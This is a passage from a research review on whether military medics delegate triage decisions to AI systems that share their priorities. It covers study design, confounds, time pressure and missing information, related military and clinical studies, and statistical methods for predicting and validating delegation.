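The preference for the aligned AI is clearly above the Phase 1 target. Even if the choices contained only as much information as one choice from each of the 64 participants, the margin of error would be about nine points either way. The result matches the Phase 2 target exactly, but with that margin the true figure could be from 76% to 94%.

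The correlation with trust is below both targets. McVay and colleagues don't say that their *r* is an intraclass correlation, but an intraclass correlation would probably miss the targets too, because it also counts differences in scale as disagreement and so is normally no higher than an ordinary correlation. DARPA describes 0.25 to 0.4 as a medium correlation for trust measures and anything higher as strong. By that standard, the alignment score is not yet the good stand-in for trust that DARPA wanted.

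The preference targets are somewhat arbitrary because DARPA based them on research into how well triage nurses perform, which provides little evidence of how strong a preference should be before a hospital uses the software.

### Trials in Britain and a test in Arizona

Most of this evidence comes from teams working on DARPA's In the Moment programme. DARPA kept evaluation separate from development, but McVay and colleagues' list of primary researchers includes staff from Raytheon BBN and from Kitware, which built AIs for the programme. Replications by other groups would therefore be especially valuable.

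The British trials in October 2025 were a step in that direction, although they used DARPA's equipment and methods. They took place at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. According to ParaData, an online archive of Britain's airborne forces, 16 Medical Regiment took part. Participants first completed desktop scenarios, then worked in virtual reality. They reviewed the decisions of a lead "medic" and said whether they trusted it enough to delegate to it. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

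Dstl published an account of the trials in March 2026 without results. How to interpret the results will depend on which AIs the trials compared. Dstl describes an aligned and a misaligned AI but no untuned baseline. Medics should find it easier to choose between an AI that shares their priorities and one with contrary priorities than between an aligned AI and an untuned one, so an 85% preference for the aligned AI in these trials would be less impressive than the American result.

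Lee (2024) ran a smaller test outside the programme for a master's thesis at Arizona State University, *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*. Lee asked 132 people, mostly recruited from a university, to choose which 13 of 20 patients a clinic should treat. Each patient had points for the severity of their condition, the profit they would bring and their relationship with the clinic. Participants had to maximise the total points while keeping relationship points at least ten above profit points. The clinic would lose 10% of its clients for every point they fell short of that margin.

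After making their selection, participants saw the point totals of a selection by a human or automated collaborator, and could keep their own or switch. The collaborators were fictional, and Lee had fixed their totals in advance. Of the 66 people whose collaborator shared the goals of the task, 39 switched, while none of the other 66 did.

The striking contrast shows little about values, because participants could have refused the misaligned collaborator's selection simply for being bad work. The selection had the same overall total as the aligned collaborator's, but it broke the rule about relationship points, so accepting it would have lost the clinic clients.

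The "aligned" collaborator matched the goals Lee had set, which were not always the participants' own. Of the 132 participants, 42 followed their own goals, and 38 of those put the sickest patients first. This may partly explain why 27 people turned down an aligned collaborator.

Ten participants with an aligned collaborator had already reached the same best solution as the collaborator. Five switched to the collaborator's version and five kept their own. The choice didn't affect the score, so it shows how people choose when the match is perfect and nothing else is at stake. Ten people are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result illustrates that a perfect match alone doesn't give people a reason to hand over a decision they have already made.

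People also switched to an aligned human more often than to an aligned machine (24 versus 15). Lee's test found no significant difference, but it compared only the two counts. If each group had 33 people, the rates were 73% and 45%, and comparing those rates directly gives a p-value of about 0.02. In interviews, some participants said they had accepted the human's selection to spare the person's feelings or help their career. A match may therefore matter more when people think the other party is human, so blinded results may not apply to software that medics know is software.

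### A weak baseline or a popular AI

Medics might prefer the aligned AI because the baseline is poor. An untuned language model has no consistent priorities in these cases, so its choices may look erratic to almost anyone. The 85% preference would then show that medics like a consistent decision-maker, whether or not it shares their priorities.

McVay and colleagues' trust results partly answer this objection. They include the misaligned AI, which the researchers had also tuned to a definite profile, and they use each AI's actual alignment score instead of its label. If only consistency mattered, medics should have trusted the misaligned AI about as much as the aligned one, and the link between trust and alignment would have been weaker or absent. The objection still applies to the 85% figure, because it compares the aligned AI only with the baseline.

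A subtler problem arises if most medics share the same priorities. Suppose 80 out of 100 medics score high on merit and 20 score low. Each chooses between a high-merit AI and a low-merit AI, and 85% of each group pick the high-merit one, perhaps because its choices are easier to defend. The match has no effect on what they choose. But the high-merit AI is the aligned one for the 80 high scorers, so 68 of them pick their aligned AI, as do 3 of the 20 low scorers. The total is 71%, which would comfortably beat DARPA's Phase 1 target.

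An AI's general popularity can produce a link between alignment and trust ratings in the same way. Showing all participants the same scenarios without telling them who made the decisions doesn't rule this out, because they could still all prefer the same AI. Cohn and colleagues, however, argue from these two controls that any variation in trust could be due to alignment.

Researchers can deal with both problems by also showing each medic an AI tuned to somebody else. They would pair a high-merit medic with a low-merit one, tune an AI to each, and have both medics judge both AIs. Each AI would then be the match for one medic and the mismatch for the other. Averaging the results for the high-merit and low-merit groups, weighted equally, cancels out any advantage that one AI has with everybody. In the example, medics would choose the aligned AI 85% of the time in one group and 15% in the other,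 an average of 50%, which correctly shows no effect of matching.

### Agreement mistaken for competence

Even that design can't show whether medics prefer a matching AI because of its priorities or because an AI that agrees with them seems better at triage.

Using the same algorithm for the aligned and baseline AIs doesn't settle this, because it makes them equally skilled but doesn't ensure that they seem so. SoarTech's estimates of injury severity help more, since they give medics less reason to suspect that a decision-maker has misread a patient's condition. But a medic who would choose differently based on the same facts can still see the decision as a mistake.

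A better test would ask medics to rate each AI's competence separately from their trust in it. It would also give them evidence of skill unrelated to the difficult cases, such as both AIs getting 19 out of 20 clear-cut cases right. If medics still preferred the matching AI, competence would be a less likely explanation. If the preference disappeared, alignment scores would still predict delegation to unfamiliar software, but perhaps not once medics had seen its record.

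Park and colleagues found a hint that agreement on decisions matters more as an AI is given more to do. Their participants first chose which advisor to ask about a dilemma, then considered the same advisors for new tasks. Between the two choices, preferences shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the advisor that shared only the participants' reasons to the one that shared both their reasons and their decisions. This could mean that people want an AI with their priorities when it acts for them, or equally that they regard an AI that reaches their conclusions as more capable.

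### Liking for similar others

People may also favour a matching decision-maker simply because it resembles them. Lee reviews trust-game experiments in which people preferred partners who behaved as they did, and research on organisations in which people preferred to work with others who had similar personalities and beliefs. If resemblance explains the results, a match on triage priorities might matter no more than a match on something irrelevant.

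Participants in SoarTech's blinded evaluations saw only decisions, without names, backgrounds or explanations, so the most obvious other forms of similarity can't explain their trust. The programme's experiments therefore show that similarity in decisions is enough to raise trust, at least a little. They don't show whether medics trust a decision-maker with their priorities because they reason that it will treat future patients as they would, or because they just feel more comfortable with it.

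To separate these explanations, researchers could have each medic judge AIs, varying separately whether they share her triage priorities and whether they share a trivial preference of hers, such as how she orders her notes. If the trivial match raised delegation as much as the match on priorities, liking would explain most of the effect. If only the match on priorities raised delegation, and did so most in new cases where those priorities affected the outcome, medics would be using the match to judge what the AI will do when they aren't there, as DARPA's hypothesis assumes.

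## Reproducing time pressure, missing information and expert disagreement

A medic who prefers an AI that matches them when there is no time pressure may choose differently with nine casualties and two minutes to decide. Most experiments on delegation give every participant the same deadline and the same amount of information. They can show that a match matters under those conditions, but not whether it would matter more or less with a shorter deadline or clearer facts. To test this, researchers have to vary the conditions at random and check that participants noticed.

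| Condition | How to vary it | How to check that participants felt it |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Long or short deadlines for the same cases | Unused time, missed deadlines, ratings of feeling rushed |
| Missing information | Show or hide one fact, such as a patient's blood pressure | Confidence in each choice, and what else participants say they needed to know |
| Expert disagreement | Use cases on which a panel of experts agreed or split | Estimates of how many colleagues would choose the same |
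| High stakes | Change how much harm a bad choice does, or make the choice binding | Ratings of how serious the outcome felt and how responsible participants felt for it |

### Time pressure

A deadline puts people under pressure only if they would otherwise take longer. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023), 32 physicians in Vienna had four hours to assess 59 critically ill patients from their records, with advice from an AI. Half the physicians finished within 179 minutes, and three-quarters had at least 37 minutes left, although the researchers describe the time pressure as high but realistic. A safer method is to time a few medics with no limit and then set the deadline at, say, half their usual time.

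The physicians sped up, from a median of 198 seconds on the first patient to 152 on the last, and followed the AI's advice about as much as before. But they may have been faster because they had learned the task rather than because of time pressure. They all had the same four hours, so the study can't show what effect a tighter limit would have had.

Feeling rushed also differs from feeling overwhelmed. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 American ambulance clinicians and reviews research on acute stress. People may become more alert in a demanding situation if they think they can cope with it, but they tend to remember less and organise their work badly if they think they can't. In a simulated cardiac emergency, paramedics under high stress still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but communicated less well and recalled less of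 the case afterwards. Researchers should therefore ask medics whether they felt able to cope, as well as whether they felt short of time.

The effect of time pressure also depends on when it occurs. According to Hou and colleagues, earlier experiments found that people rely on an AI more when they have little time to look at the problem before it makes a suggestion. Having enough time after the suggestion helps them evaluate it and makes them less likely to follow it blindly. These results are about advice, whereas a medic who delegates a decision needs the time beforehand to look at the casualties and the AI's record.

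Medics may also delegate under pressure simply because they need the help. Suppose researchers randomly give medics 90 or 15 seconds per case and offer them either a matched or a mismatched AI, with these invented results:

| Time per case | Delegate to matched AI | Delegate to mismatched AI | Effect of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| 15 seconds | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

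The short deadline raises delegation to both AIs and makes the match much less important. Researchers who tested only the long deadline would predict that most medics refuse a mismatched AI, and that prediction would be badly wrong for a mass-casualty event.

Showing that a deadline changes the effect of a match takes a large study. If each medic sees only one combination, the difference between the two effects (20 points here) has twice the standard error of their average (also 20 points). Measuring the difference as precisely as the average would therefore take four times as many medics. This is a good reason to vary only one or two of the four conditions in a study.

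### Thirty seconds a decision and a late result

Time pressure becomes harder to handle when people learn only later how their decisions turned out. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) analysed 26 video-game players who each commanded one side in six simulated naval battles. Once a minute, one AI recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and another recommended how many should attack the enemy's. Players had 30 seconds to decide while the battle went on. They could see a running score, but the effects of any one decision emerged only later, mixed with the effects of others.

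The defence AI recommended launching several defenders as soon as the enemy arrived, but players scored higher when they launched them late and gradually. After a bad game, players often left their defence unchanged and delayed their attack instead, although attack timing had less effect on the score. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong part of the process, and therefore the wrong AI.

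A medic who has handed treatment to one AI and evacuation to another could make the same mistake and take authority back from the one that was doing well. The game is only suggestive evidence of this, because the researchers inferred blame from how people played. Players who had just lost may have held back their attack out of caution, without blaming either AI. The deadline and the delay were also the same for everyone. A follow-up could show half the players how much damage each decision had caused and test whether they then corrected the right one.

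### From immersive to salient scenarios

Withholding information can make a decision realistically hard, but it can also leave participants unsure what they are deciding. After unclear cases hampered SoarTech's trial run, the team moved from what Cohn and colleagues call "immersive" scenarios, which reproduce the confusion of a real scene, to "salient" ones, which make the trade-off between patients stand out.

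The team added a TRISS score, a standard estimate of injury severity in trauma patients, which summarised vital signs that participants could already see. Without it, a medic who misread the vital signs might first treat a patient who, by her own standards, should have waited, and researchers would mistake her error for a reflection of her priorities.

Cohn and colleagues say the scores made the cases clearer without constraining judgement, but the evaluation that introduced them changed too much else to isolate the scores' effect.

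The scores may also have been biased towards saving the most lives. Doctors normally use TRISS to estimate a patient's chance of survival, which matters more for that goal than for quality of life. This might help explain why a match on lives saved at first predicted trust more clearly than a match on quality of life.

Researchers could test this by giving half the medics the same cases without the scores. If the scores only clarify, each medic who sees them should answer similar cases more consistently, while the overall split between the options should be about the same in both groups. If the scores instead move most medics towards saving the most lives, they are influencing which option medics choose.

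Scenarios that make the key information obvious are better for measuring a medic's priorities, but researchers learn less from them about decisions in the field, where she has no severity score to consult. A study can use clear cases to build her profile and then vary how much information she has when she decides whether to delegate.

An experiment on the effect of missing information should change only how much information people have. In the aircraft task that Kahn and colleagues gave West Point cadets, the harder rounds completely hid one of the three features that identified an aircraft. Difficulty also depended on the time limit, and the harder rounds always came last. If cadets took more advice in those rounds, the cause could be the hidden feature, the deadline or tiredness.

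### Thirty-two physicians, with and without explanations

An explanation supplies missing information about the AI rather than the patient. The Vienna study tested whether explanations affect physicians' reliance on the AI. For each of the 59 patients, a physician estimated the chance of survival in intensive care, saw the AI's estimate and then estimated it again. The physician then chose between intensive care and palliative care, knowing that beds were scarce.

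The researchers set one estimate for each patient in advance and randomly chose which of two supposed AI systems would show it. The physicians believed that they were working with two real systems, only one of which explained itself.

Laxar and colleagues measured reliance as "weight on advice", the share of the distance to the AI's estimate that a physician moved:

(first estimate − second estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate)

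A physician who starts at 60%, sees the AI's estimate of 30% and moves to 50% has a weight on advice of 10/30, or 0.33, which was also the median in the study. Physicians kept their original estimate in 30% of assessments. In the rest, they typically moved halfway to the AI's estimate.

Explanations made no detectable difference. The median was 0.31 with them and 0.35 without (p = 0.115). But when asked about trust at least seven months later, the physicians who could remember gave the system with explanations a median of 7 out of 10 and the one without a median of 4. Explanations may therefore improve what people say about an AI without changing how much they use it, although memories that old are weak evidence.

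The explanations were also poor. They combined real and invented factors, with randomly generated values, and some physicians questioned them. Sound explanations might have had more effect.

Physicians who reported more trust followed the advice more. The correlation was 0.56, much higher than the average of 0.15 that Patton found for trust and use of automation, probably partly because the researchers compared trust with each physician's median over 59 patients instead of with single decisions. With only 32 physicians, the true correlation could be from about 0.26 to 0.76. The physicians also rated their trust after seeing how much they had followed the advice.

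The typical shift towards the AI was only about four percentage points, but that can matter for a borderline patient. Each extra point of estimated survival multiplied the odds of admission to intensive care by 1.16. If this relationship is causal, four points would raise a patient's chance of admission from 50% to about 64%. The same shift would hardly affect a patient whom everyone expected to survive. An AI that only gives advice can therefore have the most influence on the cases that are hardest to decide.

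### Expert disagreement

Experts may agree on a dilemma that was written to divide them. Hu and colleagues, for example, didn't test whether experts disagreed about their triage scenarios. The Vienna physicians named different criteria for triage, including official checklists, frailty, urgency, available beds and their own experience. Their answers make disagreement likely but don't show which patients they would have disagreed about.

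A panel of medics who answer each case separately can show whether experts disagree about it, but five medics are too few. If 70% of all medics would treat patient A first, a panel of five would still be unanimous 17% of the time, and researchers would wrongly discard the case as too easy. A panel of 20 would almost never be unanimous, though a 10–10 split would still be compatible with anything from about 27% to 73% of all medics favouring A.

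Researchers often summarise agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two people, but one figure for a whole set of cases can mislead. If 20 experts choosing between two options are unanimous on ten cases, five for each option, and split evenly on ten others, kappa is about 0.47, which looks like moderate agreement throughout. Reporting the split for each case avoids this problem.

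An even split may also mean that the experts were guessing. Asking them again a few weeks later would help show whether they were. If nearly all of them repeat their answers, they have settled views and disagree with one another, but if about half change their answers, they are unsure and an AI has no stable preference to match.

Participants in a delegation study may not realise that experts disagree about a case, since a medic can easily assume that any sensible colleague would make the same choice. Researchers can tell only some participants how the expert panel split, to separate the effect of knowing about the disagreement from the effect of facing a hard case.

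There is little direct evidence on whether people rely more on AI when experts disagree. In the Karlsruhe experiments, people who found the choice difficult delegated it more often, but they rated the difficulty themselves, and a choice can feel difficult even when experts agree. In the aircraft task, Kahn and colleagues left the hardest rounds out of their main analysis of errors because participants couldn't check the answer by eye. Those rounds reproduced missing information but not expert disagreement, because they still had a right answer.

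The In the Moment evaluations used cases meant to be contested, and neither Cohn and colleagues nor McVay and colleagues report a comparison with cases on which experts agree. Such a comparison would be a good test of the programme's central hypothesis. Medics could watch two equally accurate AIs, one matched and one mismatched, handle contested cases. They would then learn whether the next batch was contested or clear-cut, and choose which AI should handle it.

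If medics care about shared priorities, they should prefer the matched AI for the contested batch but have little preference between AIs for the clear-cut batch, where any competent decision-maker would make the same choices. If they prefer the matched AI just as strongly for both batches, they are probably treating agreement as a sign of skill.

### Soldiers and high stakes

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system that recommends military targets and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause heavy collateral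 damage. It disappeared when participants had more detailed information.

This is evidence against the common fear that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. Whether the extra information closed the gap is less clear. A reader's comment on *AI for Military Support* (2026), Bruce Schneier's post drawing attention to the paper, indicates that the source data appeared only in the second experiment. If so, other differences between the experiments could have contributed.

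The result may not carry over to triage either. A soldier who distrusts the AI can decline the strike, which is usually the cautious choice when civilians are at risk. A medic who distrusts it has no equivalent cautious choice, because making a patient wait could also kill them. The soldiers also judged recommendations one at a time, so they never had to decide whether to give the AI the authority to strike.

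An Australian study found neither aversion nor deference to AI. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets 12 short film clips each. The cadets controlled a simulated remote weapon and were to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. In some clips, objects on the screen had labels like those an AI would add, and these were sometimes wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels detectably changed how often cadets made the right decision.

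Dobos and colleagues suggest that cadets relied on what they saw, partly because the briefing warned them that the labels might be wrong. But they often misjudged what they saw. In one set of clips, a stranger came out of a cabin holding either a rifle or a camera. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, cadets watching the sharper footage were right about 93% of the time when it was a rifle and only about 29% when it was a camera. Correct labels could therefore have improved their accuracy substantially. The study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and its analysis didn't test whether labels helped more with cameras than with rifles.

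The two studies are compatible if people give weight to an AI's input mainly when they have no other source of information. The Australian cadets could see the stranger for themselves, while the Israeli participants depended on an officer or an AI for information about the target. A medic is in both positions, because she can examine the patient in front of her but may depend on the software to know who is waiting in the next tent.

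The Israeli scenarios varied how much harm a strike would do, while the Australian study didn't test stakes as a separate condition. No one's life depended on the decisions in either study. When the Karlsruhe researchers made a donation real instead of hypothetical, the preference for delegating to AI over a human more than doubled, so the harm described in a scenario may not be a good substitute for real consequences.

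### Virtual reality

Virtual reality lets researchers combine these conditions and watch what medics do without limiting them to a list of options. In McVay and colleagues' open-world exercise, scores from desk-based probes predicted the order in which medics treated patients, which priority tags they assigned and whom they evacuated. The scores also predicted where medics positioned themselves and how they responded to a threat introduced during the exercise.

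This is better evidence for the probes than another written test, because a medic in an open scene has to notice the patients and form her own plan. But the researchers give no effect sizes and don't say which attribute predicted which behaviour. Four attributes and five kinds of behaviour allow at least 20 comparisons. A link between personal safety and the response to a threat would be much more convincing if the team had predicted it than if it was simply the strongest of 20 results.

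The exercise also tested how medics triage, not whether they delegate. According to DARPA's *In the Moment* page, the programme will also test delegation in an immersive setting. The most useful comparison would be to give the same medics the same choice of AIs at a desk and in virtual reality, in random order. If 85% chose the matched AI at the desk but only 65% in virtual reality, the desk result would not reliably predict their choices in the field.

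### What real danger adds

Researchers can simulate noise, smoke and a falling pulse, but they can't ethically reproduce the fear of dying or responsibility for a real death. A medic in a virtual reality exercise can't be wounded, lose a friend or face an inquiry into a patient's death, and she knows when the exercise will end.

Such danger could make people delegate either more or less. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Stress could also lead people to accept whatever a machine proposes, because it leaves them less attention for checking. A single incident can't show which reaction is more common.

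In real operations, people also act under orders. Kahn and colleagues say the use of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, reflected how much uncertainty commanders had accepted. They think early reports that people had only seconds to decide on each target are probably wrong. If they are right, a study that leaves each person free to choose misses much of what determines reliance on AI in war.

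Training may be a better guide to whether a medic will delegate under fire than anything she says about AI beforehand. The ambulance clinicians interviewed by Hou and colleagues spoke of "falling to the level of training" in an emergency, and the paramedics in the cardiac simulation kept up their rehearsed actions best. A medic who has never practised handing the queue to an AI may not think of doing so under fire, however well the AI matches her. Researchers can safely test part of this by having half the medics rehearse the hand-over until it is routine, then comparing the two groups in a stressful exercise.

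## Building the prediction and checking that it works

Researchers now have measures of the medic, of how closely each AI matches her, and of the conditions she works under. To predict whether she will delegate, they have to combine these measures in one model and then test it on medics whose data were not used to build it.

They need this test because a real link can still be useless for predicting what someone new will do. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, 21 chess players each shared every move with an AI. One partner chose the type of piece and the other chose the move, and the player could swap roles before any turn. Players' eyes wandered more just before a swap, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. But a model that predicted new players' swaps from eye movements and timing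 alone did no better than guessing.

Eye movements before a swap differed from those before other turns by about a sixth of a standard deviation. Over nearly 1,000 turns, that is enough to be statistically significant. But the two sets of eye movements mostly overlapped, so they are little help in predicting what a player will do next.

### One equation for the medic, the match and the situation

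Some predictors describe the medic, such as her desire for control, and stay the same whichever AI she is offered. The alignment score describes a pairing of medic and AI, while time pressure, stakes and the label on the AI describe the situation. The situation can have a large effect. In the quiz tournaments that Gor and colleagues ran, the rate at which teams muted their AIs ranged from 30% to 100%, depending on the theme of the round.

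A multilevel logistic model can combine all of these. It is logistic because the outcome is yes or no, and multilevel because it allows for the same medic making several choices. One version is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*C* + *b*₂*M* + *b*₃*T* + *b*₄(*M* × *T*) + *u* + *v* + *w*

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | The chance that this medic delegates this case to this AI |
| *b*₀ | The starting point: an average medic, an average match and no time pressure |
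| *b*₁*C* | The effect of desire for control, in standard deviations from the average |
| *b*₂*M* | The effect of the alignment score, also in standard deviations |
| *b*₃*T* | The effect of a short deadline (*T* is 1 for a short deadline and 0 otherwise) |
| *b*₄(*M* × *T*) | How much a short deadline changes the effect of the match |
| *u* | The medic's own tendency to delegate, beyond what *C* explains |
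| *v* | How readily people delegate this particular case |
| *w* | How much this AI appeals to everyone, whether or not it matches them |

The left-hand side is the log-odds, which can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. Stakes and labels would enter the equation the same way as *T*. The term *w* separates an AI's general popularity from how well it matches a particular medic, provided that each AI matches some medics well and others poorly.

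A model with a single linear term for time may be too simple. In *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, people who answered no extra question delegated 41% of the time after a five-second wait, 61% after ten seconds and 46% after fifteen. A straight line would miss this rise and fall, so researchers with several deadlines should give each its own term in the model.

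Adding terms for combinations of features doesn't always improve predictions. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) used features of an email, such as its urgency and the effort of writing it, to predict whether people would want an AI to draft it. Combinations of features made up 62% of the model's total feature importance, but accuracy was 59.5% with them and 59.7% without.

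### Two medics and two AIs

Suppose the coefficients are −0.4 for the starting point, −0.6 for desire for control, 0.8 for the match, 1.0 for a short deadline and −0.5 for the match combined with a short deadline. Maya's desire for control is one standard deviation above average, and Tom's is one below. AI A matches Maya well (*M* = 1) and Tom badly (*M* = −1), while AI B does the reverse. For now, *u*, *v* and *w* are all zero.

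With no time pressure, Maya's log-odds of delegating to AI A are

−0.4 − 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = −0.2.

To turn log-odds *x* into a probability, researchers calculate 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), which here gives 1 / (1 + 1.22) = 45%. The same steps give the other figures:

| | No time pressure | Short deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Maya, AI A (good match) | 45% | 57% |
| Maya, AI B (poor match) | 14% | 43% |
| Tom, AI A (poor match) | 35% | 71% |
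| Tom, AI B (good match) | 73% | 82% |

Suppose that Maya and Tom have to choose between the two AIs without time pressure, and that the same preferences drive the choice. Maya's log-odds are −0.2 for AI A and −1.8 for AI B, a difference of 1.6, so she has an 83% chance of choosing AI A. Tom's log-odds also differ by 1.6, so he has an 83% chance of choosing AI B. Desire for control doesn't affect these chances because it shifts a medic's log-odds for both AIs equally. Researchers who used only forced choices could therefore conclude that this trait doesn't matter, even though it strongly affects whether Maya and Tom delegate at all.

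For a new medic, *u* is unknown. If *u* has a standard deviation of 1.5, about two-thirds of medics with Maya's scores have between a 15% and a 79% chance of delegating to AI A. The best forecast for a new medic averages over all possible values of *u*, which pulls it towards 50%. For someone with Tom's scores, the forecast falls from 73% to about 68%.

The large unexplained differences that Mei and colleagues found between people and between statements don't help to predict a stranger's choices, because researchers would have only the stranger's questionnaire scores, which explained very little. After watching a medic make a few choices, researchers can estimate her *u* and predict her next choice much better.

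### The base-rate trap

A useless model can have high accuracy. In the evaluation by McVay and colleagues, medics chose the aligned AI 85% of the time, so a rule that always predicts "aligned" is right 85% of the time without using any information about the medic. A model with 84% accuracy would be less accurate than this rule.

Even a good predictor may barely improve on the rule of always predicting the aligned AI. Suppose a typical choice has an 85% chance of going to the aligned AI, and the odds fall by a factor of 2.75 (the odds ratio in that study) for each standard deviation drop in alignment. When alignment is one standard deviation below average, the chance is still 67%. It drops below 50% for only about 4% of choices, so the model and the rule would make the same prediction for the other 96%.

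When delegation is rare, trust can also be clearly related to it without making predictions more accurate. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants could reject an AI's help, check its work or delegate fully. They delegated fully in only 48 of 392 trials, so always predicting that they won't is right 88% of the time. Participants delegated fully in about 21% of high-trust trials and 2% of low-trust ones. But because even 21% is well under half, someone who knew how much each participant trusted the AI would still predict "won't delegate fully" every time, and would be no more accurate.

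In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) had 130 people work with an imperfect threat detector and grouped them by how their trust changed. Trust followed the detector's record fairly steadily in 91 people, stayed very low in 25 and swung wildly in 14. A model based on personality and attitudes put people in the right group 70% of the time, no more often than if it had put everyone in the largest group. The model did identify some people in the smaller groups, but the overall accuracy figure doesn't show this advantage.

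### Measuring rank and probability

Two other measures are more informative. Suppose a model predicts five new choices:

| Predicted chance of delegating | What the medic did | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Delegated | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | Delegated | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | Refused | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | Delegated | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | Refused | 0.04 |

The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination, which is how well the model ranks choices. It is the share of delegation-refusal pairs in which the delegation had the higher prediction. Three delegations and two refusals make six pairs. The model ranks five of them correctly and misranks only the pair with the refusal at 0.6 and the delegation at 0.4, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For the 392 trials above, knowing only whether trust was high or low gives an AUC of about 0.72, although it does not improve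 accuracy.

The Brier score is the average squared error, so lower is better. Here it is 0.86 / 5 = 0.172. The medics delegated three times out of five, and predicting 0.6 for every choice would score 0.24, so the model does better than the base rate. In a study where 85% of choices favour the aligned AI, predicting 0.85 every time scores 0.1275, so a model must score below that to beat the base rate.

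The Brier score also reflects calibration, meaning how closely the predicted probabilities match how often people actually delegate. Suppose the five predictions had been 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.92. The order is the same, so the AUC is still 0.83, but the Brier score is 0.35, much worse than the score from always predicting the base rate. Such a model would badly mislead a hospital planning how many medics it needs on shift, because the model predicts that nearly everyone will delegate. With more data, researchers can check calibration directly by taking all the predictions near 70% and seeing whether medics delegated in about 70% of those cases.

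### New people, new cases and new sites

These measures mean little if researchers calculate them on the data they used to build the model. They should hold some data back for testing, and how they split the data determines what the test can show.

| What they hold back | What success would show |
|---|---|
| Choices picked at random | The model can fill gaps in the records of medics it already covers |
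| All the choices of some medics | It works for new medics facing the same cases |
| All the choices about some cases | It works for new cases with the same medics |
| Everything from one site | It works for people with different training and colleagues |

The chess study tested its model on players whose data had not been used to train it. The researchers had turned 971 role choices by 20 players into 5,935 one-second snapshots. A random split of the snapshots could have put parts of the same turn in both the training and test sets, and the model could then have scored well by recognising the turn. The researchers also selected 30 of more than 1,000 features without using data from the test players.

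Related cases should also stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026), a study of how to combine AI and human judgements of papers, keeps all the reviews of a paper on one side. In triage, two versions of a case with the blame swapped between patients should stay together, because a model trained on one can partly predict the other.

A strict test uses both new medics and new cases. With 64 medics and 20 cases, researchers might build the model from 48 medics' choices on 15 cases, then test it on the other 16 medics' choices on the remaining five. This leaves 480 of the 1,280 choices unused, but it matches real use most closely, because both the medic and the casualties will be new.

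McVay and colleagues report no test on people whose data were held back from model fitting. Their participants came from two sites, so they could fit a model to data from one site and test its predictions at the other. Accurate predictions would be encouraging, though two sites are too few to estimate how much sites vary in general. Predicting delegation in a new field would be an even harder test.

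### What 256 observations are worth

McVay and colleagues' 256 observations came from 64 people, four from each. A medic who delegates once is more likely to do so again, so her second answer adds less information than a new medic's first. If *N* is the number of observations, *m* the number per person and *r* the correlation between two answers from the same person, the effective sample size is

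*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

With an assumed correlation of 0.3, this gives 256 / (1 + 3 × 0.3) = 135. The table shows how the correlation would change the margin of error around a figure of 85%, if it came from all 256 observations:

| Correlation within a person | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 4.4 points |
| 0.3 | 135 | 6.0 points |
| 0.5 | 102 | 6.9 points |
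| 1 | 64 | 8.7 points |

This correction suits averages and traits. It can be too severe for the effect of alignment, because each medic judges both well-matched and poorly matched AIs, so her own judgements can be compared. The multilevel model handles both situations if researchers let the effect of alignment vary between medics. The model also needs to allow for differences between cases in the same way. If all 64 medics had judged the same four cases, the study would provide little evidence about a fifth, and adding more medics would not change that.

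*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used data from 206 trials with 27 people and a method that allows for repeated answers from the same person. It tested whether the link between people's confidence and their use of the AI's answer differed between two kinds of support. The estimated ratio was 0.94, but the 95% interval ran from 0.56 to 1.59, so the link could have been much weaker or much stronger with one kind of support than with the other.

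### How a model can look better than it is

Researchers can get very different results from the same data by analysing it differently. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people about whether to use an AI. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. The paper compared each revision of these estimates with the revision that probability theory recommends. A slope of 1 means that people revised by the full recommended amount.

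Biswas and colleagues found a slope of 0.49 across all the trials they could classify, which suggests that people learn too little from experience. But people left their estimate unchanged 67% of the time. In the trials where they changed it, the slope was 0.95, which suggests that they learn almost perfectly. The researchers report both figures and warn against reading the second as a measure of learning. A team that chose between the figures after seeing the results could have supported either conclusion. The same concern applies to SoarTech's rescoring of its quality-of-life data.

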